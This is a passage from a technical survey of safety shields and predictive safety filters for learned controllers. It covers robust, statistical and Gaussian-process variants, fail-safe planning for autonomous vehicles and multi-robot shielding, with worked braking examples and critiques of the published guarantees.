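where no slack ξ_i is negative. The margins start at Δ₀ = 0 and grow with each step. The filter then keeps the slack values fixed and finds the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the softened constraints.

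Because the margins grow with each step of the plan, the penalty for being in the forbidden strip grows too. If the margins grow by one centimetre per step, the penalty is one centimetre larger at step 3 than at step 2, so the best plan crosses the strip as early as it can. The function h_f handles plans that cannot reach the terminal set within the horizon. It is at most zero in that set, and in a region around the set some action always lowers it, so each new plan can end closer to the set than the last.

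Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the weight α is large enough, h is a control barrier function. This means that h can stay at zero once it is there, and that their filter lowers h at every step where it is above zero. If no further disturbances occur, the state converges to the region where h is zero, which lies inside the feasible set of the original filter.

The theorem covers only starting states where h is below a certain level, and it allows the machine to break the limits on the way back. The limits must therefore lie far enough from anything the machine must never touch. If the car's limit is a line one metre in front of the wall, a car pushed forward by ten centimetres stops just past the line, but if the limit is the wall itself, softening the constraint does not prevent the crash.

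Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a car travelling at about 5 m/s that had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. With a horizon of 50 steps of 0.05 seconds, all the example runs returned to the safe region, even those that started at the extreme points of the region the theorem covers.

The filter now has to solve two optimisation problems at every step, although it can solve the one for the slack while the learned policy is still computing its proposal. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, reduce the work by training an approximation of h in advance. The filter then looks only one step ahead and requires h to fall, or to stay at zero. If the proposed action meets this condition, the filter can approve it after evaluating the function once. Errors in the approximation weaken the guarantee, so the state may settle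 near the safe region instead of inside it, at a distance that depends on the size of the errors. Didier and Zeilinger tested this version only on simulated miniature racing cars.

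## Allowing for disturbances and an uncertain model

As the example of worn brakes showed, a wrong model can lead to a crash. Designers usually know how a machine behaves only within limits, so suppose the car's brakes may deliver anything between 1.5 and 2 m/s². At 40 metres and 8 m/s, the learned policy proposes +2, which would take the car to 31 metres and 10 m/s. Full braking from there could go as follows:

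| Seconds of braking | Strongest brakes: d (m), v (m/s) | Weakest brakes: d (m), v (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31, 10 | 31, 10 |
| 1 | 22, 8 | 21.75, 8.5 |
| 2 | 15, 6 | 14, 7 |
| 3 | 10, 4 | 7.75, 5.5 |
| 4 | 7, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 6, 0 | −0.25, 2.5 |

With the weakest brakes, the car needs 33.5 metres to stop, so the shield must reject the acceleration it accepted before and brake instead. A second later, the car is about 33 metres from the wall and moving at 6.5 m/s at most, so the shield can accept the next +2 acceleration. The horizon must also be longer, because stopping from 10 m/s may take seven seconds instead of five.

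For this car, one simulation with the weakest brakes covers every case, since weaker braking always leaves the car closer to the wall and moving faster. Most machines have no single worst case. For a drone flying between two walls, for example, the most dangerous gust direction depends on which wall the drone is near.

### Planning for the worst case

The robust approach follows all the possible outcomes together. Let z_i be the planned state after i steps, and B_i the set of deviations that disturbances could have caused by then. The true state lies somewhere in z_i + B_i, and these sets form a tube around the plan. The shield accepts an action only if

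z_i + e ∈ S for every e in B_i, at every step i, and

z_N + e ∈ S_f for every e in B_N,

where S contains the safe states and S_f is the terminal safe set. Engineers call this constraint tightening, because the plan has to stay inside smaller versions of both sets. If the car could be half a metre further forward than planned, the plan must stop it at least half a metre from the wall. The terminal set must also be invariant under every permitted disturbance, which is what the ball construction described earlier provides.

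With these changes, the induction proof still works. When the shield rejects a proposal, the backup policy takes the machine to a state in the tube. Every trajectory the backup policy can produce from that state was already in the tube, so it also ends in the terminal set.

A tube can become very wide if nothing corrects the machine's deviation from its plan. For example, if disturbances move the machine by up to 10 centimetres per step, it may be 1.5 metres off its plan after 15 steps. A feedback controller that halves the deviation at each step keeps it below 20 centimetres, however long the plan is. As with any tracking controller, the plan must leave some control effort available for these corrections.

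All this depends on a bound on the disturbances, and common noise models, such as the Gaussian distribution, have none. Li and Bastani point out that a guarantee for an unlimited run is then impossible, since each step carries some chance of a disturbance that throws the machine out of the safe states. If that chance is one in a million and the machine takes ten steps a second, the chance of at least one such disturbance in a full day is about 58%. A designer can still guarantee safety as long as no disturbance exceeds a chosen bound, or guarantee it with a stated probability.

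### Robust MPS: boxes around simulated recoveries

Li and Bastani's robust MPS estimates the tube from random simulations. It simulates many recoveries, each with its own random disturbances, and for each time step fits a box around the deviations from the planned path. It then shrinks the safe states and the terminal set by these boxes, and checks that the planned path stays within the shrunken safe states and ends in the shrunken terminal set.

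A new recovery could still leave a box that contains all the simulated ones. Li and Bastani use statistical learning theory to bound this risk. With confidence 1 − δ, a box around M simulated states with n coordinates contains a new state with probability at least 1 − ε if

M ≥ (n log(2eM/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε².

For four coordinates and ε = δ = 0.01, this takes about 600,000 simulations. The proof uses n as the VC dimension of the family of boxes, a measure of its flexibility, but the correct value is 2n. Fixing this nearly doubles the number of simulations. The risks for the individual steps then add up over the recovery.

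Running so many simulations before every action is impractical, so Li and Bastani computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They used 1,500 simulations, which by their formula guarantee only about 84% coverage per box at 99% confidence. They acknowledge that reusing the boxes breaks the guarantee, and that their way of estimating the terminal set does too.

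The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Li and Bastani tested a cart-pole system and two kinds of simulated particle moving among obstacles, randomly changing the velocities by up to 0.01 at each step. Robust MPS was safe in all 150 runs of each task, which gives 95% confidence in a failure rate below about 2%. Ordinary MPS, which ignores the disturbances, was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone. On the hardest task, robust MPS lowered the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

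### Statistical MPS: counting successes

Bastani and colleagues' statistical MPS simulates the proposed action and the recovery K times, with new random disturbances each time, instead of estimating a tube. The shield accepts the action only if all K simulations reach the terminal set safely.

If the true probability of failure is at least ε, the chance that all K simulations succeed is at most (1 − ε)^K. The shield therefore uses the smallest K for which

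(1 − ε)^K ≤ δ,

so that it wrongly accepts such an action with probability at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, K is 459. For ε = δ = 0.00001, it is about 1.15 million. The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula, because each simulation only has to answer yes or no.

The test rejects an action after a single failure, so it also rejects many actions that meet the limit. With K = 459, it rejects an action with a failure risk of 0.1% in 37% of cases, and one with a risk of 0.5% in 90% of cases. The published safety proof wrongly assumes that the test errs in either direction with probability at most δ. The theorem still holds, since a wrong rejection only starts or continues a recovery, but the shield is more conservative than ε implies.

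Bastani and colleagues compared the time per decision on the cart-pole task, using their own estimates for robust MPS:

| ε = δ | K | Statistical MPS | Robust MPS (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

The gap widens because K grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of simulations for robust MPS grows as 1/ε². Even so, three seconds is far too long for balancing a pole. At the same speed, 1.15 million simulations would take about two hours per decision. Running simulations in parallel helps, but probably not enough for the smallest values of ε.

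### A risk budget for the whole run

With a constant ε, the guarantee of statistical MPS applies to each accepted action, not to the whole run. If a machine faces a 1% risk of an unrecoverable gust at every step, each action meets a limit of ε = 1%, but the machine has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and almost no chance of surviving 1,000.

To limit the risk over a run of known length, the designer can divide it among the steps. A total of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves 0.00001 per step, which is where the 1.15 million simulations come from. For a run of unlimited length, the shares have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. Bastani and colleagues use

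ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

and the same formula for δ_t. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares add up to ε and δ, and the chance of any accident is at most ε + δ.

With totals of 1% for ε and δ, the number of simulations needed rises quickly, from 837 for the first decision to 24 million at step 100 and 3.1 billion at step 1,000. Bastani and colleagues expect practical implementations to keep ε and δ constant and accept a guarantee that applies only to each step. The number of simulations can be reduced somewhat because only accepted actions need a share of ε, since an override continues a recovery whose risk the shield has already counted.

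The machine may also stay in the terminal set indefinitely, and none of the budget is left to cover that time. The holding policy must therefore keep it there with certainty, which again requires bounded disturbances.

In their experiments, Bastani and colleagues used K = 59, which corresponds to ε = δ = 0.05. (The paper prints 0.95, evidently by mistake.) Besides the cart-pole system described earlier, they simulated a bicycle that had to pass two obstacles. The learned policy alone was safe for most of each run but always had an accident at some point, whereas the shielded bicycle never did. In about half the runs, though, the shielded bicycle stopped and made no further progress, probably because an obstacle blocked the way. When they enlarged the obstacles and added noise to the actions, the holding policy controlled the bicycle almost all the time.

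The theorem allows a 5% chance of failure at each step, so it guarantees almost nothing over runs of 200 or 1,000 steps. The harder tests also used Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, while the theorem assumes bounded noise. All 100 runs of each task were safe, which is therefore much better evidence of safety than the guarantee, at least for those tasks.

### Errors that repeat

Disturbances such as gusts change from moment to moment, but a wrong model tends to be wrong in the same way at every step, and simulations have to reflect this. Suppose the car's braking strength is equally likely to be anything between 1.5 and 2 m/s². If each simulation draws one strength and keeps it, about 24% of recoveries that start 31 metres from the wall at 10 m/s hit it. If each simulation draws a new strength every second, the weak and strong draws largely cancel out and only about 2% of recoveries hit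 the wall, which makes a dangerous action look fairly safe.

Statistical MPS can handle errors that repeat within a simulation, because it only requires the simulations to be independent of each other. In an appendix, Bastani and colleagues describe a method for models learned from data. The program adds the result of each simulated step to the model's data before simulating the next one, so a run that begins with weak brakes continues with weak brakes.

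### A model learned from data

The methods so far require the designer to know the distribution of the disturbances, or at least their limits. Goodall presents a shield that uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics while the machine operates. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a bell curve instead of a single value. The curve is narrow near past observations and wide far from them. If the car has only braked gently, the predicted curve for full braking is wide, and the shield allows for that uncertainty.

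The shield uses one Gaussian process for each number in the state. It starts with a bell curve around the measured state, predicts the next state under the backup policy, and repeats this up to the horizon. The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so at each step the shield replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then checks the ellipsoid

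(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ z².

Every ellipsoid must lie within the safe states, and the last one within the terminal set. The designer chooses z to match the permitted risk per step.

This calculation takes no longer for a smaller risk, since only z changes. Goodall compares it with statistical MPS, which would need about 46,000 simulations per decision for ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. (Goodall gives ε as 0.00001, but this number and most of the published safety bounds fit 0.0001.)

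The guarantee requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that the real dynamics stay within a known multiple of the uncertainty it predicts. It also requires the true distributions to be close to Gaussian. In Goodall's tests, they were broadly Gaussian in most of the tasks. That supports the approximation near the centre, but the guarantee depends on the far tail. Checking the probability of a one-in-10,000 event takes far more than 10,000 samples.

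Two other problems make the ellipsoids too small. The formula for z comes from a one-dimensional bell curve, where a risk of 0.0001 gives z ≈ 3.7. This is right for a single straight safety limit, but when the state has four numbers, an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 99.2% of the distribution, and the shield needs the state to stay inside a series of ellipsoids. Containing 99.99% in four dimensions requires a z of about 4.85, or more if the risk is divided among the steps of the recovery. The calculation also treats the model's error at each step as independent of earlier errors, which is the mistake in the brake example. The published bounds, such as at least 98% safety for a cart-pole run, therefore do not follow from the method as described.

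#### Results

Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. At the end of training, it was perfectly safe in all ten. In seven, it had the highest average reward of the perfectly safe methods, including two ties. The other shields compared, MPS and a later version of it, knew the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or sensor noise, so matching them is a good result.

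However, Goodall reports safety violations early in training, before the models were calibrated. A shield that learns its model is therefore least reliable when the learned policy is least experienced. A designer could first collect data with the backup policy alone, inside the terminal set, and let the learned policy act only once the predictions have proved accurate.

The shield also needs a backup policy and a terminal set from the start. For the one-legged Hopper robot, Goodall derived the backup policy from the simulator's dynamics, which a designer could not do for a machine whose dynamics were unknown.

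The Hopper results also show that a safety score can mean little. Ordinary MPS and its later version scored 1,000 points, the same as Goodall's shield earned by overriding every step. A method that has no shield and only penalises unsafe behaviour during training scored 1,005 and was safe in 97.6% of runs.

The cost is easier to see in a cart-pole task called cartpole2, which rewards the cart for moving at a target velocity:

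| Method | Average reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shield | 30.7 | 100% |
| MPS with exact dynamics | 43.2 | 100% |
| Later version of MPS with exact dynamics | 65.1 | 100% |
| CPO, no shield | 152 | 98.0% |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 171 | 81.1% |

The last two are standard training methods that limit the expected number of violations. MPS reached only 43.2 even with exact dynamics and no noise, so most of the gap between 30.7 and 171 probably comes from the backup policy, the terminal set and the way the shield switches, rather than from the uncertain model.

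### Neural networks that may be wrong

Neural networks handle large amounts of data better than Gaussian processes, which become slow. But the optimiser in a predictive safety filter searches for any plan that the model predicts to be safe, so with a neural-network model it may find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong there.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* adds a constraint against this. The filter uses several networks trained on the same data, each of which predicts the next state and how much random noise to expect. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, so strong disagreement suggests too little data. The filter rejects any plan that enters a region where the predicted noise is too small a share of the total uncertainty, which also includes the disagreement. That region shrinks as the machine collects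 data.

Within the trusted region, the filter's tube provably contains every possible state if the networks never underestimate the noise and have no systematic error there. The designer must also know a bound on the noise and how quickly the dynamics can change. In a cart-pole test with these quantities known, all 100,000 simulated runs stayed in the predicted tube.

The simpler version tested during reinforcement learning had no feedback controller, used an approximate tube and softened the constraints, which removes the guarantee. For a drone with 12 state variables, the tube was wide enough to contain only 40% of the predicted distribution. This filter still allowed far fewer violations than an earlier neural-network filter on the cart-pole and drone tasks, with about the same reward. The optimisation is still too slow for real-time use.

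### Learning the unknown numbers

Sometimes the designer knows the equations but not all their parameters, such as a drone's mass or a car's braking strength. The shield can then start with a cautious range for each unknown parameter and narrow it during operation. If measurements show that the car's brakes deliver at least 1.8 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes at most 28 metres, and the shield can again accept the acceleration at 40 metres and 8 m/s.

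*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) builds a filter on this idea. The filter simulates the backup policy with the current parameter estimates and adds a safety margin for their possible error, which shrinks as the error bounds do. In a simulation, a drone was about 59% heavier than in its original model, which also had five other wrong parameters. A filter that used the original model intervened too late and let the drone fly too low. The adaptive filter kept it within all the limits.

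The margin can be very large at first. In the general formula, an error can grow exponentially along the recovery, at a rate L that measures how sensitive the dynamics are. With L = 1 per second, the margin for a constant model error is 1.7 times the size of that error after one second and 147 times after five. Daş and colleagues suggest a short horizon or a narrow initial range, and note that tighter formulas exist for some systems. If no action satisfies the conditions, the filter can switch to the backup policy, which must work for every permitted value of the parameters from the start.

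A car that never brakes hard provides little data for learning about its brakes, so its margin stays wide, which is safe but reduces performance. Changing parameters are more dangerous. The bounds in the drone example only shrink, which is valid if the mass is fixed. But if a car's brakes overheat on a long descent, a bound learned at the top of the hill is wrong at the bottom. The drone's estimator also assumes that the unknown parameters are the only source of error, so gusts and noisy sensors would need a separate allowance.

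### Errors in the measured state

A shield starts its simulation from a measured state, which may also be wrong. Suppose the car's brakes are reliable again, but its position sensor can be off by 1 metre and its speed sensor by 0.5 m/s. If the sensors read 40 metres and 8 m/s, the true values could be 39 metres and 8.5 m/s. After an acceleration of +2, the car would then be at 29.5 metres and 10.5 m/s and need 27.75 metres to stop. The shield can still accept the acceleration, but the margin has fallen from 6 metres to 1.75.

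When the machine's current state is uncertain, a tube starts from a set of states instead of a single one. Goodall sets the size of the first ellipsoid from the known sensor noise. Bastani and colleagues note that statistical MPS can start each simulation from a state drawn at random from those the machine might be in.

The simulation must also give the backup policy noisy readings, because real sensors are noisy. Noise doesn't change a policy of full braking, but a controller that balances a pole reacts to every error. If a sensor always errs in the same direction, the simulation should draw that error once and keep it for the whole run, as with the worn brakes.

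Some of the state may be hidden altogether. In another test by Bastani and colleagues, a simulated bicycle drove along a hallway and detected the walls only with a laser scanner. The shield accepted an action only if the bicycle could stop within the visible area. This in effect treats everything out of sight as an obstacle.

### What the methods promise

| Method | Promise | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
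| Worst-case tube | Certain, for an unlimited run | Known bound on disturbances; terminal set invariant under all of them |
| Adaptive backup filter | Certain, for an unlimited run | Constant parameters in known ranges; valid error bounds; a backup policy that works for all the ranges |
| Neural-network filter | Certain in the full version; none in the version tested in learning | Trusted region identified correctly; known noise bound; valid terminal set |
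| Robust MPS | Probable per step | Known noise distribution; new boxes for every check |
| Statistical MPS, constant ε | Probable per step | Known noise distribution; invariant terminal set |
| Statistical MPS, shrinking ε | Probable over a whole run of any length | The same, with bounded noise and ever more simulations |
| Gaussian-process shield | Probable over a whole run | Calibrated model; nearly Gaussian errors; larger ellipsoids than published |

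A shield can test some of these conditions while it runs by comparing each measured state with the set it predicted one step earlier. If the car brakes fully from 10 m/s and is still doing 8.7 m/s a second later, the brakes delivered only 1.3 m/s², so the assumed minimum of 1.5 m/s² is wrong. One such miss disproves a worst-case bound, provided that the sensors are accurate. To test a probabilistic guarantee, the designer has to count misses over many steps. Ellipsoids that should contain 99.99% of states will miss about once in 10,000 steps on average, so ten misses in that many steps would mean that the model is badly calibrated.

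## Recovering among moving obstacles and other agents

When the only obstacle is a wall, the car's standstill states form a terminal safe set because nothing but the car moves. On a shared road, a lorry can drive into a stationary car, so the set "stopped and touching nothing" is no longer invariant. If other road users may do anything physically possible, they can eventually reach every point on the road, so no state is safe forever and no terminal safe set exists.

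The designer can assume limits on what other agents do, such as a top speed. Such a limit alone is not enough, because even a slow pedestrian can walk into a parked car. The designer also has to weaken the definition of safety or rule out some movements altogether.

### Stopping before contact

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a weaker definition called passive safety, which requires the robot to come to a full stop before any contact, so the safety constraint becomes "no contact while moving". A stopped robot satisfies this constraint for as long as it stays stopped, so the set of standstill states is again a terminal safe set. The proof for MPS then works as before, provided that the simulation includes the worst movements other agents could make.

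The car needs more room when an obstacle may be moving toward it. Braking from 10 m/s takes 25 metres and five seconds. A pedestrian approaching at up to 2 m/s can cover 10 metres in that time, so the car needs 35 metres. An oncoming car travelling at up to 10 m/s can cover 50 metres, which raises the total to 75 metres.

If every moving robot and obstacle is passively safe, no collisions occur. Otherwise, a passively safe robot is at least stationary when something hits it, which reduces the impact. But passive safety does not restrict where the robot stops, so a car that stops on a railway crossing satisfies the definition.

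### Places that stay safe under traffic rules

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) defines legal safety as the requirement that an automated vehicle never cause an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, show how to find terminal sets under such rules. They assume, for example, that others have known acceleration limits, do not reverse in a lane, and change only into lanes with the same direction of travel. They use the rules to argue that a car standing behind a stopped vehicle, within a certain area of the lane, is in a safe state.

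The vehicle ahead may still be moving when the car makes its plan, so the terminal set has to change with time. From any state in S(t), the invariably safe set at time t, the car can avoid collisions at all later times under every movement the prediction allows. A plan that ends at time T must end in S(T). Invariance now means that the holding policy takes every state in S(t) to a state in S(t + 1). The shift argument for the predictive safety filter still works because the appended action moves the end of the plan from S(T) to S(T + 1).

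Computing the largest such sets takes too long in traffic, so Pek and Althoff use two formulas that each describe part of them. The first gives a following distance at which the car can stop without hitting the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. If both vehicles brake at 2 m/s² and react instantly, a car travelling at 10 m/s behind a vehicle doing 8 m/s needs a gap of 25 − 16 = 9 metres, the difference between their stopping distances.

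The second formula gives the distance needed to swerve into the next lane, if the car would be safe there too. With the limits that Pek and Althoff later used on a test car (braking at 4 m/s², sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds), stopping from 12.5 m/s in front of a stationary obstacle takes about 23 metres, while moving 3.5 metres sideways takes about 15. Below roughly 7.5 m/s, braking needs less room than swerving.

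These sets do not prevent every collision. If the vehicle ahead crashes into a queue and stops abruptly, the car behind needs 25 metres to stop but may have only 9. Pek and Althoff say the car behind would not be accountable, because the other driver broke the rules.

### Fail-safe trajectories

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, build a shield from these sets. In each planning cycle, it works as follows:

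1. Any planner, including a learned one, proposes a trajectory, usually based on the most likely movements of others.
2. A prediction program computes all the areas that others could lawfully occupy at each future moment.
3. The shield finds the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car is still in the invariably safe set. From there, an optimiser plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted areas and ends in the invariably safe set. It brakes if that is enough and swerves otherwise.
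4. If the optimiser succeeds, the car may follow the proposal up to that moment, with the fail-safe trajectory as its continuation. If not, the car keeps to the last trajectory that passed, including its fail-safe part.

The car starts at a standstill, so by induction it always has a verified trajectory to follow. It can return to normal driving as soon as a new proposal passes. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the same induction. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) also plans for the worst case in the background, while its main planner allows for only part of the uncertainty.

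#### Test drives and recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they used a malicious planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, and the shield stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved to avoid a vehicle that cut in and braked, and a pedestrian who stepped into the road. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three scenarios. The vehicle that cut in existed only in software, and a foam figure with simulated movement stood in for the pedestrian, so the experiments tested planning and control more than perception.

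To see how often the shield would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. Afterwards, they ran the shield on the recordings and treated the driver's inputs as proposals. On the drive with the most interventions, it approved 6,056 of 6,157 proposals and rejected 101, or 1.6%. They examined each rejection by hand:

| Reason for rejection | Number | Justified, in their view |
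|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Solver error | 14 | No |
| Vehicle outside the mapped lanes | 7 | No |

More than half of the rejections were unjustified. The 18 rejections for uncertainty are also debatable, since the shield had poor information and the situation may not have been dangerous. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. These results suggest the shield would rarely disturb normal driving. They cannot show how many accidents it would prevent, because it never controlled the car on these drives.

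*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre can cause a collision if other road users break the rules. For instance, Pek and Althoff's optimiser ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane because they are required to keep a safe distance. Braking hard in front of a tailgater could therefore cause a crash that the optimiser does not account for.

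### Planning within the visible space

Predictions of others' movements must also allow for what the sensors cannot detect. Pek and Althoff place stationary virtual obstacles at the edge of the field of view so that the car can always stop within the space its sensors have covered.

For the car in the running example, the visible distance replaces the distance to the wall. The car needs v²/4 metres to stop, so if 25 metres of clear view remain after the action, its speed then must be at most 10 m/s. To hold 10 m/s for another second, the car must see 35 metres ahead beforehand, 10 for the action and 25 for stopping. A sensor with a range of 25 metres lets it hold about 8 m/s, and holding 20 m/s requires a range of 120 metres.

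A stationary virtual obstacle does not account for a pedestrian who walks out of the hidden area. If someone could approach from the edge of the view at 2 m/s, a car with 25 metres of clear view can be moving at only about 8 m/s after the action. At that speed it needs 16 metres to stop, and the pedestrian walks 8 metres while it brakes. If hidden cars could approach at 10 m/s, the limit is about 4 m/s.

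Traffic rules can make such limits less severe. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses them to narrow its predictions of where hidden road users could go. Its safety argument requires the predicted areas to include everywhere those road users actually go.

### Terminal conditions built at run time

In *OcclusionCBF*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) build a terminal condition from the areas a robot cannot see. At each sensor update, their filter encloses every hidden area in a polygon, with a margin for the sizes of the robot and the obstacles. It then moves the edges outwards at the highest speed a hidden obstacle could have. The simulated backup manoeuvre must avoid the growing polygons and end in a time-varying set that the backup policy never leaves.

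Each update must keep the area predicted for a given moment within the area previously predicted for that moment. For example, the area predicted now for five seconds ahead must contain the area predicted one second later for four seconds ahead. A recovery that avoids the first area then also avoids the second. Under these conditions, Kim and colleagues prove that the filter always has a solution and that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle the prediction covers. However, the theorem assumes that the robot's state is still recoverable after each update. That assumption could fail if a large moving obstacle suddenly blocks the view and creates a new hidden area nearby.

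The experiments used a simpler terminal condition, which required only a minimum distance from the polygons. The minimum was half a metre for a robot that needs time to brake and zero for one that can stop at once. The polygons grew at 1 m/s, the robots' top speed, so a robot at the edge of the terminal set could stay in it only by retreating at full speed, which the distance condition does not ensure.

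At the highest obstacle densities, the first robot completed 70% of its 100 random scenes and the second completed 86%. The other runs ended in a collision or with no permitted action. The method still did better than the five it was compared with, and each decision took less than 5 milliseconds on average. In a test with real robots at a blind crossing, the robot using the method steered away from the hidden area before the other robot appeared. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the robot reacted too late and crashed.

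*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, in which a model that interprets images and text predicts how visible objects will move, for example that a loose ceiling fixture may fall. The filter then checks the backup manoeuvre against the predicted positions. The proof covers only the predictions. With a chosen probability, the predicted areas contain all the listed objects at all the listed times, if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration data. In simulation, 149 of 150 runs were safe, compared with 65 for a backup filter that used only current positions. Without the statistical margin on which the proof depends, 148 were safe, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction.

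#### A learned terminal condition

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains a neural network to supply the terminal condition for a predictive controller. A Hamilton–Jacobi solver first computes safe sets for 20,000 local maps with stationary obstacles. The solver takes one or two seconds per map, while the trained network takes about 2 milliseconds. The trained network outputs a second, much smaller one that the controller can evaluate quickly while planning.

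The dissertation tests this on a delivery robot in ten arrangements of obstacles. With a half-second horizon, the controller with the learned terminal condition reached the goal in eight arrangements, while two controllers without it never did. With a three-second horizon, it reached the goal in nine, and the other two in seven and eight. A good terminal condition thus helps most when the horizon is short.

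However, the learned sets contain errors. In validation for one robot model, 1.6% of all states were ones that the solver had found unsafe but the network accepted. According to the dissertation, recursive feasibility is not guaranteed.

A version for moving obstacles calculates the distance to each obstacle's predicted position directly, and the network learns only how much to subtract from it. Because this amount can never be negative, the condition never accepts a state inside an obstacle, however wrong the network is. This is the construction's only guarantee, and for moving obstacles it depends on the predicted positions being accurate. The condition can still accept states where a crash is certain. For the car and the wall, the correct amount to subtract is v²/4, or 25 metres at 10 m/s. If the network gives 20 instead, the condition accepts the car at 22 metres, which is too close to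 stop. In simulations and on real robots, the learned conditions avoided collisions better than methods based on geometry alone.

### Several robots under one controller

Multi-agent MPS controls all the robots, so it does not have to predict what the others will do. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, a central computer has access to every robot's state and simulates all the backup policies together. In their main example, the terminal safe set consists of the states in which all the robots are at rest and none is touching another robot or an obstacle. This set is invariant because no moving robot remains that could hit a stationary one.

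The joint guarantee requires every robot to follow the same backup policy as in the simulation. Two cars approaching each other at 10 m/s can stop within a gap of 50 metres if both brake. If one holds its speed, the other needs a gap of 75 metres just to stop before being hit. The guarantee therefore does not cover human drivers or robots with unknown backup policies.

Applying ordinary MPS to the whole group as if it were one machine would make every robot brake whenever one was in danger. Zhang and colleagues instead first simulate all the robots following their learned policies for one step, followed by the joint recovery. If the recovery fails for some robots, they switch only those robots to the backup policy, then repeat the check, because a braking robot may now be in another's way. If the check still fails but identifies no further robots to switch, all of them use the backup policy.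 This is safe by the same induction as for a single machine. For N robots, the procedure takes at most N + 1 checks, whereas trying every combination could take 2^N.

The simulations used three or four robots and three or four obstacles, with 500 runs for each comparison. With four of each, the learned policies alone kept a robot safe for a whole run less than half the time. Both ordinary MPS and the new method kept every robot safe in every run, but the robots reached their goals far more often with the new method, in many cases about ten times as often. The new method's success rate was close to that of the learned policies with three robots but well below it with four, probably because the robots got in each other's way more often and had to brake.

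## Measuring how much performance the shield costs

When a shielded machine performs badly, the shield may be blocking safe actions, substituting poor ones, or causing the learned policy to learn poor behavior. Several measures help distinguish these causes, but each can be misleading on its own.

### The recoverable share of the viability kernel

No shield can guarantee safety outside the viability kernel, so one measure of conservatism is the share of the kernel that is recoverable. In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) judge safety filters mainly by the size of the recoverable region.

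For the car, take distances up to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 m/s, and let it brake continuously instead of in one-second steps. These states form a rectangle with an area of 500. Full braking works wherever d ≥ v²/4, so the recoverable area is

∫₀¹⁰ (50 − v²/4) dv = 500 − 1000/12 ≈ 417,

which is the whole kernel. A backup policy that brakes at half strength needs v²/2 metres, which leaves an area of about 333, or 80% of the kernel. Full braking with a horizon of only three seconds works up to 6 m/s, which gives 282, or 68%. The standstill states alone form a line and have no area.

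The 80% depends on the choice of rectangle. It would be 71% with distances up to 25 metres and 98% with distances up to 500 metres, because even weak brakes are good enough far from the wall. The designer should therefore count the states the machine is likely to meet in use. Shares are also hard to compare between machines. A set that is 10% narrower than the kernel in each of 12 directions has only 28% of the kernel's volume.

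The kernel is unknown for most machines, but Li and colleagues could compute it for a pendulum, whose state has two numbers. They compared it with the sets of states from which two neural networks could recover, using a grid of 2,400 starting points. One network had learned to reach the terminal set as fast as possible, using the method of Bastani and colleagues. The other had learned to reach it without leaving the safe states. With the same amount of training data, the second network could recover from a much larger set of states, which covered nearly all of the kernel.

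For larger systems, the designer can sample states that the shield treats as unrecoverable and use an optimiser to search for a safe plan from each one into the terminal set. Finding a plan proves that a better backup policy could recover from that state, but a failed search is inconclusive because the optimiser may have missed a plan.

### Where and how often the shield steps in

In their comparison of backup-based filters, Kim and colleagues use the filter-inactive set, which contains the states where the shield leaves the proposed action alone. This set depends on the learned policy as well as on the shield. In the original car example with one-second steps, at 10 m/s the shield accepts an acceleration of +2 from 47 metres, coasting from 35 metres and full braking from 25 metres. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two shields under the same learned policy, provided that both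 give the same guarantee. (A shield that never intervened would have the largest inactive set of all.)

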